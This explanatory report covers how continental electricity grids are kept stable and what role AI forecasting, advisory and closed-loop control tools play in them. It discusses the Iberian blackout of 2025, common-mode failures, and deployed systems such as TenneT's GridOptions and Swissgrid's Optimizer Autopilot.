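# AI control of electricity grids and the risk of a continent-wide blackout

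## How a continental grid is kept stable and who controls it

An electricity grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local cables that supplies users with power. Over the past century, operators joined town and national grids into larger ones, a few of which now span much of a continent. Automatic controllers handle most of the second-by-second running of these grids, and some operators and equipment makers are adding artificial intelligence (AI), mainly machine learning, to that control. Whether one faulty or hijacked AI controller could black out a continent depends on how a continental grid stays stable and who can give it orders.

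### One frequency, many control rooms

A synchronous area is a region whose alternating-current grids run at one shared frequency, 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. EU law, as reproduced in *Article 2 Definitions* (2020), describes it as "an area covered by synchronously interconnected TSOs". A TSO, or transmission system operator, runs the high-voltage grid of a country or region in real time. The large generators in a synchronous area turn in step, so those in Portugal and Poland speed up and slow down together.

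Continental Europe forms one such area. Until 2009 it comprised 34 TSOs in 24 countries and served more than 500 million consumers, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *European context and key definitions*. The Baltic countries joined in February 2025 and added about 10 gigawatts (GW), according to the US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025). North America has two large areas, the Eastern Interconnection (roughly everything east of the Rocky Mountains) and the Western Interconnection, while most of Texas has its own grid. An official US table, *Noncoincident Peak Load by North American Electric Reliability Corporation Assessment Area* (2011), gives regional peak loads for 2010 that add up to about 573 GW for the US part of the Eastern Interconnection, compared with 129 GW for the Western. These figures are old, and the Eastern sum somewhat overstates the load at any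 one moment because regional peaks fall at different hours.

No single control room runs any of these areas. Balancing authorities each keep generation and load matched within their own territory. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, counts 36 of them in the Eastern Interconnection and 37 in the Western, including some in Canada and one in Mexico. Reliability coordinators watch wider stretches of the grid in real time, as WECC's *The Bulk Power System* explains for the West. Dick Mills, a retired power engineer, writes in Physics Forums' *AC Power Analysis* that regional control centres are the highest level in the United States, with no national or continental centre above them.

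Europe's arrangement is similar. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the rulebook for operating the high-voltage grid, makes each TSO responsible for the security of its own control area. Regional coordination bodies send recommendations, and each TSO decides whether to follow them. One TSO in every synchronous area collects frequency data and alerts the others when frequency strays too far, but it has no power to command them.

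Operators command their own areas separately, but they follow common rules, and their controllers can act partly on shared data. In the United States they follow over 100 mandatory reliability standards, according to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024). On the European continent, a framework agreement in force since April 2019 also covers TSOs outside EU law, according to ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs. European operators exchange live measurements through a common IT tool and may also link some of their controllers. If one area has too much power while another has too little, "imbalance netting" can adjust the inputs of both areas' controllers so that they do not activate opposing reserves. The European Commission requires a fallback that cuts this exchange to zero or to a safe value.

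### Frequency and inertia

The wires of a grid store practically no energy, so generation has to match consumption and losses at every moment. When a large power station disconnects, customers keep drawing the same power. The missing energy comes from the rotating mass of the generators still running, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If customers suddenly disconnect, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. The energy stored in these spinning machines, called inertia, slows any such change.

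The speed of the fall follows from elementary mechanics. A mass with moment of inertia J and angular speed ω holds the kinetic energy E = ½Jω². After a loss of supply ΔP, this energy drains away at the rate ΔP, and differentiating gives ΔP = Jω × dω/dt in magnitude. Putting 2E/ω² in place of J, and frequency in place of angular speed, leaves:

rate of change of frequency = nominal frequency × lost power / (2 × stored kinetic energy)

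If a grid running at 50 Hz loses 3 GW of supply when it has 1,200 GW-seconds of stored energy, the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 3 / (2 × 1,200) = 0.0625 Hz per second. With 300 GW-seconds, it starts to fall at 0.25 Hz per second, four times as fast.

The two amounts of stored energy are round numbers for illustration, but 3 GW is the actual "reference incident" for Continental Europe, the largest sudden imbalance that the European Commission requires the area's fastest reserves to cover. The Commission also sets 0.8 Hz as the largest momentary deviation to expect from such an event, beyond which emergency measures start. At the initial rate, frequency would fall by 0.8 Hz in 12.8 seconds in the high-inertia case and in 3.2 seconds in the low-inertia one. Both times are pessimistic, because a real fall levels off earlier as plants respond and many motors slow down and draw less power.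 Even so, higher inertia gives slower controls more time to act.

*Need for Synthetic Inertia*, by the TSOs' association ENTSO-E, warns that frequency becomes much harder to hold when inertia falls across a whole synchronous area. It also warns that after a system split, in which an area breaks into parts with different frequencies, some operators who normally rely on inertia elsewhere could run short of it. The 300 GW-second figure may therefore be more relevant to a fragment of Europe than to the whole.

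### Voltage is a local matter

Frequency is practically the same across a synchronous area, but voltage differs at every substation, and operators must correct it close to where the problem occurs. They do so mainly with reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but sets voltage levels. Equipment raises the voltage around it by supplying reactive power and lowers it by absorbing reactive power. High-voltage lines also supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

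A grid can have enough inertia and enough reserve and still fail through its voltage. This happened in continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. EPRI found plenty of inertia on the peninsula before the event and reserves sufficient for a sudden loss of 2 GW. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a rapid rise in voltage then set off a chain of generator disconnections in Spain:

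- at 12:32:57, 355 megawatts (MW) in Granada;
- at 12:33:16, 727 MW in Badajoz;
- at 12:33:17, 928 MW across five provinces.

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further. By 12:33:19 frequency was falling and the peninsula was losing synchronization with the rest of Europe. At 12:33:21 the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

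Those three losses total 2,010 MW, well below the 3,000 MW that the continent's reserves should cover, although small rooftop units also disconnected and the total grew as the cascade continued. Load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers, began, but ENTSO-E found that it could not stop a collapse driven by overvoltage. Shedding load relieves a shortage of power, but it also reduces the flow through the lines, which tends to raise voltage.

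The panel found no single root cause, but two of the factors it lists concern control. Many Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power followed their output and did not respond to voltage. The shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, had to be switched manually. About 58 percent of their capacity was in service at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

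### The layers of control, from fastest to slowest

Every grid has several layers of control that act at the same time. The table's times for droop and secondary control are those the European Commission sets for Continental Europe.

| Layer | What it measures | What acts | How fast | Local or central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Current, voltage or frequency at one line or machine | A circuit breaker, which disconnects that equipment | A fraction of a second | Local |
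| Inertia and inverter response | Inertia: nothing, the response is physical. Inverters: voltage and frequency at their own terminals | Spinning machines; the software of batteries, solar and wind plants | Inertia: at once. Inverters: a fraction of a second to seconds, depending on settings | Local |
| Droop control | Frequency at the unit | Power stations, batteries and some loads | Half by 15 seconds, all by 30 seconds | Local |
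| Secondary control | Area control error | Plants that receive new targets from the operator's controller | Starts within 30 seconds, complete within 15 minutes | Central, within one area |
| Dispatch | Estimated state of the grid, forecasts, offers from plants | Output levels of all controllable plants | Every 5 to 15 minutes | Central, within one operator's or market's territory |
| Human operators | Control-room displays, alarms, telephone calls | Switching, orders to plants, manual load shedding | Minutes | Central in each control room, with staff at substations as a fallback |

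A protection relay disconnects a line or machine when a measured value leaves its set limits, without instruction from a control room. The European Commission obliges TSOs to choose settings that clear faults quickly and selectively, to provide backup protection in case the main relay fails, and to agree on the settings of cross-border lines with their neighbours. Relays are designed to protect individual equipment, however, and disconnecting a generator to protect it may harm the grid. ENTSO-E found that many generators in Spain had protection settings that diverged from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the system.

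Inertia comes from any machine that spins in step with the grid. An inverter, the electronic device that connects solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines to the grid, contributes only what its software allows. ENTSO-E's *Need for synthetic inertia (SI) for frequency regulation* uses the term "synthetic inertia" for inverter responses that replace the effect of a spinning machine "to a prescribed level of performance". It cautions that the grid's dynamic behaviour will depend on how plants provide synthetic inertia.

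Under droop control, each participating unit adds more power the further frequency falls below target, and does the reverse when frequency rises. In Continental Europe, the full reserve of 3,000 MW must be active at a deviation of 0.2 Hz. That is a response of 15,000 MW per hertz, so after a loss of 1,000 MW, frequency would settle about 0.067 Hz below target, even without any help from customers' motors. Thousands of devices can share this work without communicating, because they all measure the same frequency.

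What droop control cannot do is bring frequency back to 50 Hz. Its response shrinks as frequency recovers. This is the task of secondary control, which in Europe works from the area control error (ACE):

ACE = ΔP + K × Δf

Here ΔP is the difference between an area's actual and scheduled exports, Δf is the frequency deviation, and K is the natural response of the area's plants and loads to that deviation, in megawatts per hertz. A controller in each area sends new targets to plants until the ACE is zero.

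An example with invented numbers shows why the formula has two terms. Suppose that the whole synchronous area responds with 20,000 MW per hertz and that area B loses a 1,000 MW plant. Frequency settles 0.05 Hz below its nominal value. Area A, with a K of 1,500 MW per hertz, has added 75 MW through droop control, and this flows out across its borders. Its ACE is 75 − 75 = 0, so its secondary control does nothing. Area B, with a K of 2,000 MW per hertz, has replaced 100 MW itself and draws 900 MW from outside. Its ACE is −900 − 100 = −1,000 MW, which matches the output it lost, so only B's controller has to act.

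The arithmetic is the same if no plant fails and B's controller wrongly orders its plants down by 1,000 MW. The neighbours' droop control would supply 900 MW and hold frequency about 0.05 Hz low, at the edge of the normal range, but their secondary control would not correct the fault, so B's operators would have to. The European Commission requires operators to order changes in generation or consumption in their own territory once the error exceeds 750 MW for more than 30 minutes and they see no sufficient remedy in cross-border reserves.

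Secondary control is also closed-loop, which means that software acts on the grid without a person approving each action. The Commission requires this of Continental Europe's TSOs and specifies that they use a proportional-integral controller, whose output depends on the present error and the sum of past errors. Automatic central control is therefore normal practice even without AI. Engineers can analyse this simple algorithm on paper, which is harder to do with a neural network.

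Dispatch works on a slower cycle. According to the National Academies' *Case Studies*, PJM, which serves more than 61 million people in 13 eastern US states and the District of Columbia, runs its real-time dispatch program every five minutes. The program uses the present state of the grid to calculate, for ten minutes ahead, the cheapest combination of plant outputs within the network's limits. It handles voltage only roughly, because the full alternating-current problem takes too long to solve. Engineers instead work out reactive limits in separate studies and enter them as approximations.

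### The N-1 rule and the energy management system

Dispatch must leave a margin for accidents. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must be able to lose any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator, while the remaining elements stay within their limits. If two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW and no other route exists, together they may carry only about 1,000 MW.

Operators check that the grid meets the rule with the energy management system, the control-room software that gathers measurements, estimates the state of the grid and sends commands. Sensors fail and disagree, so a program called a state estimator first computes the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings. The software then simulates the loss of each item on a list of contingencies. The European Commission requires this simulation at least every 15 minutes. Mills writes on Physics Forums that American regional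 centres simulate hundreds of thousands of failures, and he blames the failure of this function in Ohio for the cascading blackout of 2003. At PJM, the energy management system passes the limits it finds directly to the dispatch program, so an error in the estimated state could affect the orders to power stations within minutes.

The N-1 rule has gaps by design. European operators need not comply during switching or while they prepare a remedy. They also need not comply when the consequences would stay local, unless national law requires it. After one element fails, the grid may be unable to withstand a second failure until operators have rearranged it. In its basic form, the rule covers only elements that fail one at a time.

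### Single points of failure and common-mode failures

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone brings down the whole system. The standard remedy is to keep a spare. The European Commission requires TSOs to have redundant tools for state estimation, frequency control and switching, as well as a plan for the loss of critical tools. It also limits each unit's share of Continental Europe's droop reserve to 5 percent, or 150 MW, so that losing one unit has little effect.

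A common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of several components for one shared reason, such as the same software or the same wrong setting. Spares do not help if they share the fault. Twenty units of 150 MW would make up the entire 3,000 MW droop reserve with each unit within the 5 percent limit, but if all twenty ran the same defective program, they could all fail together. A milder, real example is the Spanish plants with a fixed power factor. None was broken, but all failed to respond to rising voltage for the same reason.

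European rules call several failures with a common cause an "exceptional contingency", and TSOs must include those with a high impact in their simulations. This helps only if somebody has thought of the shared cause in advance. Mills argues instead that the variety of equipment makes a widespread attack harder. In his experience utilities have bought nearly every make and age of device, so an attack on even a quarter of the devices of one type might have to cover some 10,000 makes, models and versions. This is one engineer's estimate and mostly concerns substations and conventional power plants. It may not hold for newer equipment if fewer manufacturers supply it.

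### Three tests for a controller

Whether a given controller could black out a continent, with AI or without, comes down to three tests.

For Continental Europe, a reasonable yardstick for whether a controller commands enough power to upset the grid is a sudden change of 3,000 MW, since the fastest reserves must cover that much. Smaller changes can also upset it. The Spanish collapse began with less than 3,000 MW because the power disappeared where voltage was already too high. Low inertia or reserves already in use would also reduce the amount needed.

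Relays and droop control can hold the grid independently of the controller if they take their own measurements and follow settings that the controller cannot change. Droop control is not independent, however, if the batteries that provide it run the software that has failed. Human operators can also hold the grid if the fault leaves them enough time.

A transmission system operator has authority only within its own area, and its controller normally has the same limit. But a fault in the controller can affect other areas through power flows, or appear in several areas if their operators have bought the same software. Physical separation can still limit the damage. When the lines to France disconnected in April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power, but the rest of the European system experienced no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

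A controller would be a single point of failure for a continent only if it controlled enough power, no independent system could keep the grid stable despite its fault, and the fault spread beyond one operator's area. The faulty secondary controller in the example above is far from being one, because it controls 1,000 MW and its neighbours' droop control still works.

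## Why solar, wind and batteries push grids towards automated coordination

Engineers designed droop and secondary control for grids that drew most of their power from large stations with spinning generators. Solar, wind and battery plants are smaller and far more numerous, and they mostly connect through inverters. Solar and wind output also varies with the weather. Operators have responded with more automation, and some researchers argue that the grid needs AI as well. Operators' figures strongly support the case for automation but offer less support for AI.

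### Less inertia, faster response

Great Britain, a synchronous area of its own, illustrates the change. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps the country's inertia above a minimum, which it has lowered from 140 to 120 gigavolt-ampere-seconds (GVA.s, equivalent here to gigawatt-seconds). This saved consumers over £200 million in 2024, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025). NESO then proposed a minimum of 102 GVA.s, to save about £96 million more over a year. Ofgem withheld approval in December 2025 but approved the proposal in May 2026, in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026).

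If Britain suddenly lost 1 GW of supply, frequency would start to fall at 0.18 Hz per second with 140 GVA.s of inertia and at 0.25 Hz per second with 102 GVA.s. At the lower inertia, it would reach 49.2 Hz, the level NESO tries to stay above, in about 3.3 seconds if nothing responded.

Under the new policy, NESO plans to buy another 200 MW of Dynamic Containment, a service in which batteries and other fast equipment automatically counter a fall in frequency. This software-controlled response in effect replaces some of the spinning mass. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) estimates the risk of a fall to 49.2 Hz at about once in 23 years under the new policy, the same as under the old floor.

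This trade depends on the response working. Keith Bell, the engineering professor who reviewed the proposal for Ofgem, considered NESO's reasoning mostly sound but asked for robust evidence that Dynamic Containment performs under a wide range of conditions. NESO has since published comparisons of simulated and recorded frequency, and the two agree closely for a large disturbance in March 2025. But NESO's model treats the whole country as a single node, so it cannot show differences between regions. NESO will lower the floor in stages that it can pause or reverse.

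On the European continent, inertia used to come free with the generators, but it now requires investment in grid equipment or in the capabilities of other plants (ENTSO-E, 2025). *Inertia in the Dutch power grid* estimates a substantial shortfall in the Netherlands against the minimum levels that European operators are planning. Ireland is buying a further 14 GVA.s of inertia from low-carbon sources, according to the SEM Committee's *Low Carbon Inertia Services (LCIS) Procurement Phase 2 Decision Paper (SEM-26-011)* (2026).

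### Weather, prices and small inverters

ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, reports in *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026) that renewables supplied half of the EU's electricity in 2025 and that daily price swings were about five times as large as in 2020. Prices matter for grid control because many devices can react to the same price at once. If 400,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each started charging when a cheap tariff began, demand would jump by 2,000 MW. Bell recommended that NESO study such behaviour in more depth.

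Forecasts help operators prepare, but they can be badly wrong. Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a consultant's critical analysis, compared NESO's demand forecasts with actual demand over 13 months. The average error was 675 MW, or 2.6 percent of average demand, and the largest was 4,931 MW. Weather can cause part of such an error, because it affects how much rooftop solar panels reduce the demand that the operator sees.

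Weather also affects whether whole countries export or import electricity. The Austrian transmission operator APG reports that Austria could export electricity on only 112 days in 2025, down from 243 in 2024, and that it imported a record net 106 GWh on 1 February 2026, when wind and sun were scarce. Such long shortages call for power stations, storage and lines, which no control program can replace.

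The number of plants is a separate difficulty. Germany added almost 10 GW of solar capacity in 2025, according to *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026) by the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator. That is the capacity of about ten large conventional power stations, or about a million rooftop systems of 10 kilowatts, each with its own inverter. The actual number of new systems is lower because some are large solar parks, but operators still cannot telephone each owner. They also cannot see many of these devices. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) lists this lack of visibility into equipment behind customers' meters among the main new problems for US control rooms.

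### Voltage and redispatch

When solar and wind output changes, this changes the flows on nearby lines, which changes the voltage. Operators who switch equipment by hand need time to notice the problem, choose a remedy and carry it out, and in the Iberian blackout of 2025 they did not have enough time. Figures on how often voltage changes too fast for manual switching are scarce. Swissgrid's *Procurement costs* reports that the Swiss operator's spending on reactive energy and voltage maintenance rose from 60.5 million francs in 2024 to 63.6 million in 2025, but spending is a poor measure of how fast voltage changes.

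Redispatch means changing the output of power plants to relieve overloaded lines. If a line from a windy north to an industrial south is full, the operator lowers output in the north and raises it in the south. EU operators spent €4.3 billion on such congestion measures in 2024, covering 60 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to ACER findings reported by the trade publication Strategic Energy.

It would be natural to expect this work to grow every year, but the record is mixed:

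- In Germany, the total volume was 30.3 TWh in both 2024 and 2025, while costs rose about 4 percent to €3.07 billion, according to the Bundesnetzagentur.
- In the first quarter of 2026, the German volume fell by 9 percent and costs by 11 percent, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q1 2026* (2026) shows.
- Austria needed redispatch on 282 days in 2018 and 203 in 2024, according to APG's *Ausbau Netzinfrastruktur für Versorgungssicherheit*. The number rose again to 215 in 2025, APG reports.
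- In Switzerland, redispatch costs fell from 44.0 million to 7.1 million francs between 2024 and 2025, Swissgrid reports.

German operators expect output reductions to grow from 15.5 TWh in 2025 to about 22 TWh in 2027 and 25 TWh in 2029, with equal increases in output elsewhere. Their forecast, which the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) published, depends heavily on weather and fuel prices.

The sources of redispatch work in Germany have clearly changed. Grid operators cut 94 percent more solar output in 2025 than in 2024, partly because the spring and summer were unusually sunny. Congestion in distribution networks, the lower-voltage grids that serve towns and villages, caused 35 percent of renewable redispatch, up from 26 percent the year before. In the sunny second quarter the share reached 49 percent, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Redispatching with renewables in the second quarter of 2025*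 (2025). Distribution operators do not replace the power they cut, so someone else has to make up the shortfall. More of the work therefore involves small plants and several companies at once.

### The computing problem

To choose a good redispatch, an operator has to solve an optimal power flow problem: find the cheapest plant outputs that meet demand without overloading a line or pushing a voltage out of range. In the full alternating-current version, the power P entering the grid at each node i must satisfy

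P_i = V_i × Σ_j V_j × (G_ij × cos θ_ij + B_ij × sin θ_ij)

Here V is voltage, θ_ij is the difference in phase angle between nodes i and j, G and B describe the lines between nodes, and Σ_j is the sum over all nodes j. A similar equation holds for reactive power. Because the equations multiply unknown voltages together and use sines and cosines of the angles, a program has to solve them by repeated approximation. It may find a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, or fail to find one in time.

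The equations apply to very large networks. Choi and colleagues describe a control-room model of North America's Western Interconnection with 15,973 nodes and 11,006 lines. Each node has one voltage and one angle, so the model has about 32,000 unknowns. Also solving for the voltages after the loss of each line, to satisfy the N-1 rule, would raise the number of unknowns to about 350 million.

Operators need new dispatch results within minutes, so they simplify the calculations, as PJM does with voltage. A program can skip the many outages that threaten no limit. The checks can also run in parallel, because the result for one outage does not depend on the others. If each check took a tenth of a second, 11,006 checks would take 18 minutes on one processor and 11 seconds on a hundred.

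Opening a circuit breaker can divert power from an overloaded line at almost no cost, but switching is harder to optimise because a breaker is either open or closed, so a program cannot move gradually towards a better setting. A hundred breakers allow 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, configurations, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

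The problem is smaller than that in practice, because optimisation programs can discard whole groups of configurations without testing each one, and an operator will rarely want to change more than a few switches at a time. There are 166,750 ways to change one, two or three switches. Testing each of these against the loss of every line would still take about 1.8 billion calculations, or three weeks on the hundred processors above, so a program that quickly picks out the promising options would be valuable.

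### What a learned model gains and gives up

Machine learning offers such a shortcut. Engineers use a conventional program to solve many thousands of cases, each with different demand, weather and plant availability. They then train a neural network to reproduce the solutions. Given a new case, the trained network produces an approximate answer through a fixed series of multiplications and additions, without repeating the slow search.

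A neural network's answer may violate the power flow equations or the grid's limits. If it sets the output of 100 plants 10 MW too low each, the grid is 1,000 MW short, and droop and secondary control have to make up the difference. Similarly, a line with a limit of 1,000 MW could carry 1,010 MW when the neural network predicted 990 MW. Even if the average error is low, errors near the limits can cause such overloads.

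A learned model is also least dependable in situations its training did not cover. Opening a line changes the equations that describe the grid, so a network trained on one layout may do badly on another. Choi and colleagues describe an everyday case in state estimation, where sensors report power flowing through a line whose breaker the software records as open. They write that graph neural networks, which represent the grid as linked nodes, cannot handle this mismatch effectively.

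Published accuracy figures need careful interpretation. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) reports that a model trained on data from the Eastern Interconnection was 85 percent reliable. But PNNL, a US government laboratory, also calls this figure a measure of the model's confidence in its own decisions, which is not the same as accuracy. In the same work, experts' ratings predicted some of the model's behaviour that its confidence scores could not.

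A sensible compromise is to have the learned model propose switching options and a conventional program check them. The model could rank the 166,750 options, and the program could test the top fifty against all outages. A poor ranking would cost money or miss a good option, but the program would reject unsafe options unless the same error, such as a wrong breaker position in the data, affected both the model and the check.

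### Does the grid need AI?

The claim that the grid needs AI combines three separate claims: that it needs automation, that it needs coordination over wide areas, and that it needs machine learning.

The case for automation is close to conclusive. No human can respond within the 3.3 seconds of the British example, and no control room can call thousands of small plants one by one. But this supports extending the automatic control that grids already have, which need not involve AI. A relay as simple as a thermostat can connect a reactor when voltage passes a set limit.

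Some tasks on the grid require wide-area coordination. An overload in one region may require more output in another, and a country short of wind has to arrange imports. ENTSO-E's *Market Report 2026* (2026) describes two platforms that Europe already has for this kind of work, PICASSO and MARI, through which operators exchange the energy that restores frequency after an imbalance. Choosing the cheapest offers within the limits of cross-border lines is a standard optimisation problem. Wide-area coordination is no use in the first seconds after a fault, when equipment has to act on what it measures locally.

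Machine learning is well suited to forecasting, which relies on finding patterns in past weather and demand. Better forecasts could let operators hold fewer reserves, and detailed wind forecasts could let them raise the power limits on lines that the wind is cooling. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of congested lines in the United States at over $20 billion a year. But most machine-learning forecasts underperform in extreme weather, according to Choi and colleagues.

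CSIS overstates the case when it says that coordinating thousands or millions of small devices in real time "can only be unlocked through recent advances in AI". An aggregator with a million 5 kW batteries controls 5,000 MW. If it needs 500 MW, it can tell every battery to deliver 10 percent of its maximum power. This rule ignores overloaded local cables and owners' wishes. Machine learning might help with those, but so might conventional optimisation and price signals, which CSIS does not rule out.

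### The case against a central learned controller

An engineer could accept all the pressures described above and still see no need for a central learned controller in the fast control of a grid, because better local equipment may be enough.

Most inverters today are grid-following, meaning they measure the voltage wave at their terminals and inject current in step with it. They need other equipment to maintain that wave. A grid-forming inverter sets voltage and frequency itself and shares the load with its neighbours through droop control. When a nearby power station disconnects, the phase angle between the inverter's voltage and the grid's widens, and more power flows out almost at once. The inverter needs no command for this, but it needs stored energy and cannot exceed the current its electronics can bear. A draft EU code would introduce grid-forming requirements for batteries and inverter-based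 power plants, according to ENTSO-E (2025).

Synchronous condensers cover much of the rest. A synchronous condenser is a spinning machine similar to a generator but with no turbine to drive it. It draws a little power from the grid to keep turning, provides inertia, and supplies or absorbs reactive power automatically as voltage changes. Grid operators can buy inertia as a separate service, and these machines are one way to provide it without burning fuel. Frontier Economics' *Evolution of the GB inertia market* lists 15.6 GVA.s still under contract from the third round of Britain's stability tenders. That is about 15 percent of the new national minimum.

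Conventional software already handles much of the slower work. Choi and colleagues, who favour more AI in control rooms, report that US transmission control rooms typically complete state estimation within 60 seconds and succeed in about 99.9 percent of cases, without using machine learning. They also report that real-time data refresh every 4 to 10 seconds. A central controller that relied on these data could miss the first 3.3 seconds of the British example entirely, however good its algorithm.

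This argument is persuasive for the fast tasks, but it assumes that the local devices work well together. Respondents to NESO's consultation asked for more study of sub-synchronous oscillations, in which power swings back and forth more slowly than the grid's frequency. No continent-sized grid has yet run mainly on grid-forming inverters. Where machine learning helps with fast control, it could also run on the local devices. Yousu Chen, a power-systems engineer at PNNL, argues for moving it there so that decisions can be immediate.

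Local control has a firmer limit in congestion. A battery that measures only the shared frequency cannot tell which line is overloaded. Somebody with a wider view has to decide which plants to turn down. This leaves machine learning a plausible role in tasks that allow minutes or hours:

- forecasting demand, wind and sunshine;
- proposing redispatch and switching for a conventional program to check;
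- scheduling large fleets of batteries, chargers and solar plants within local limits;
- sorting alarms, which Choi and colleagues estimate may have exceeded 100,000 a day in Texas during the winter storm of 2021, compared with a normal 1,000.

Operators seem to largely agree. In an International Energy Agency survey cited by CSIS, 23 percent reported using AI in daily operations such as load forecasting, and 70 percent reported using it for asset management and planning. For critical decisions, operators preferred software in an advisory role.

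Potential savings may still lead operators to give learned models more direct control. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argues that operators keep costly safety margins because they do not know exactly how close the grid is to a blackout, and he puts British balancing costs at over £3 billion a year. He directs a publicly funded British programme on provably safe AI and wants mathematical guarantees before AI takes on such work. His essay, published weeks after the Iberian blackout, suggests that AI could have helped by timing batteries better and steadying frequency, but voltage problems drove the collapse. This does not undermine his economic argument, but an operator who trusts a model enough to shrink the safety margin has less protection when the model is wrong.

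## What AI systems control in grids today

When a grid operator reports using AI, it may mean a program that predicts tomorrow's wind or one that sends power stations commands to change their output. The risk of a blackout depends more on how much the program is allowed to do on its own than on the type of algorithm it uses.

Most of the documented AI in grid control rooms forecasts or advises, but at least one European transmission system operator has moved to closed-loop control, in which software sends commands without waiting for human approval. Other systems would do less about a line that was going to overload at noon tomorrow. Forecasting software would only predict the wind and demand behind the overload. An advisory program would propose a remedy, such as opening or closing switches, which control-room operators would carry out themselves if they agreed. Some programs would also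 send the commands, but only after an operator had approved them.

### Forecasts

Forecasting is the best-established use of AI in grids. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, says machine learning can make forecasts more accurate and give operators real-time recommendations. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is working with Google on AI forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that US utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first.

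A forecast can indirectly change how much electricity power stations generate. If a dispatch program uses a demand forecast directly, nobody approves each number, and reserves have to cover any error until the program adjusts dispatch.

Choi and colleagues write that some companies have run their own machine-learning projects for forecasting and maintenance, but that many others avoid the technology because it takes expertise, labelled data and computing power. Drawing on its own experiments, PJM (2024) sees enormous potential in AI but does not expect to realise it quickly. It lists five needs that a company must meet to deploy AI and keep it running.

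### Advice on switching

The Dutch TSO, TenneT, has one of the best-documented advisory tools, GridOptions, which proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines by rearranging substations. Lines meet in a substation at metal bars called busbars. When an operator opens the coupler, a switch between two busbars, the substation splits into two nodes and power takes different routes through the grid, without the cost of redispatch.

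Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers nine substations in a congested part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. It works on the evening before each day of operation:

1. A fast, simplified power flow calculation tests every permitted layout for each period of the next day, including the loss of single elements. No layout may have more than three open couplers.
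2. A filter keeps the layouts that stay within limits for the longest time.
3. A shortest-path algorithm, of the kind that navigation software uses, finds good schedules for the day. Each step has a cost that reflects line loading and the amount of switching, and the program repeats the search with different weights for these costs.
4. The program groups similar schedules and keeps about 20 to 30 varied ones.
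5. The commercial software that operators already use checks these with a full alternating-current calculation.
6. Operators compare the results on a dashboard and choose.

This version of Viebahn and colleagues' tool contains no learned model, although the paper lists artificial intelligence among its keywords. The tool relies on exhaustive calculation, which is possible only because the area is small. If each substation has one coupler and, once split, ten ways to divide its lines between the busbars, nine substations allow 87,691 layouts with at most three open couplers. A hundred substations allow about 162 million. Viebahn and colleagues name machine learning as one way to speed up the tool for larger areas.

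Even with nine substations, the full calculation took too long for daily use, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar schedules every evening. TenneT therefore first deployed the tool with a fixed shortlist of schedules, to be updated about once a month after discussion with operators. Each evening the software tested only these schedules against the next day's forecast. Viebahn and colleagues reported that relatively simple schedules often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent, but they had not yet published a detailed analysis over many days.

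*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observation in TenneT's control room, confirms that GridOptions is in use and that it only assists operators, by giving them context and recommendations. Operators cannot respond to it or correct it. TenneT may have added machine learning since then. A case study by LF Energy (2026), an open-source software foundation, lists "ML-driven topology optimisation" among the company's measures against congestion.

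Other operators use switching advice in much the same way. NESO found partly developed tools in use at 13 transmission system operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, with savings of up to $100 million. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and passes advice to the control room. NESO's count covers switching optimisation in general, so it does not show how many of the 13 use machine learning. NESO estimates that full automation would take several years and cost £50–100 million.

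In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* describes software that reads the estimated state of the grid and recommends switching sequences to operators. It also notes that special protection schemes already use switching to correct problems. These schemes act automatically, but they follow rules that engineers wrote in advance for particular faults.

None of these descriptions includes a machine-learning program that operates switches itself after an operator approves the action. In practice, operators still mostly approve an action by carrying it out themselves.

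### Switzerland's automatic balancing

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission system operator, uses a system called Optimizer Autopilot to balance the grid. It predicts the gap between generation and consumption, selects the cheapest suitable offers of balancing energy and activates them without human approval. According to Steiner's article *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, published on Swissgrid's website, the system moved into productive operation between January and May 2025. Operators monitor the grid and regularly check the results.

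The Autopilot grew out of several master's theses. Swissgrid first used it as an advisory tool, but operators were sceptical and had little time for it, so the company brought interns into the control centre to increase its use. Swissgrid then connected the recommendations directly to its operating processes, removing the human approval step that had been the main obstacle to using the tool. Advisory tools elsewhere could be automated in the same way if operators find them useful but too slow to consult.

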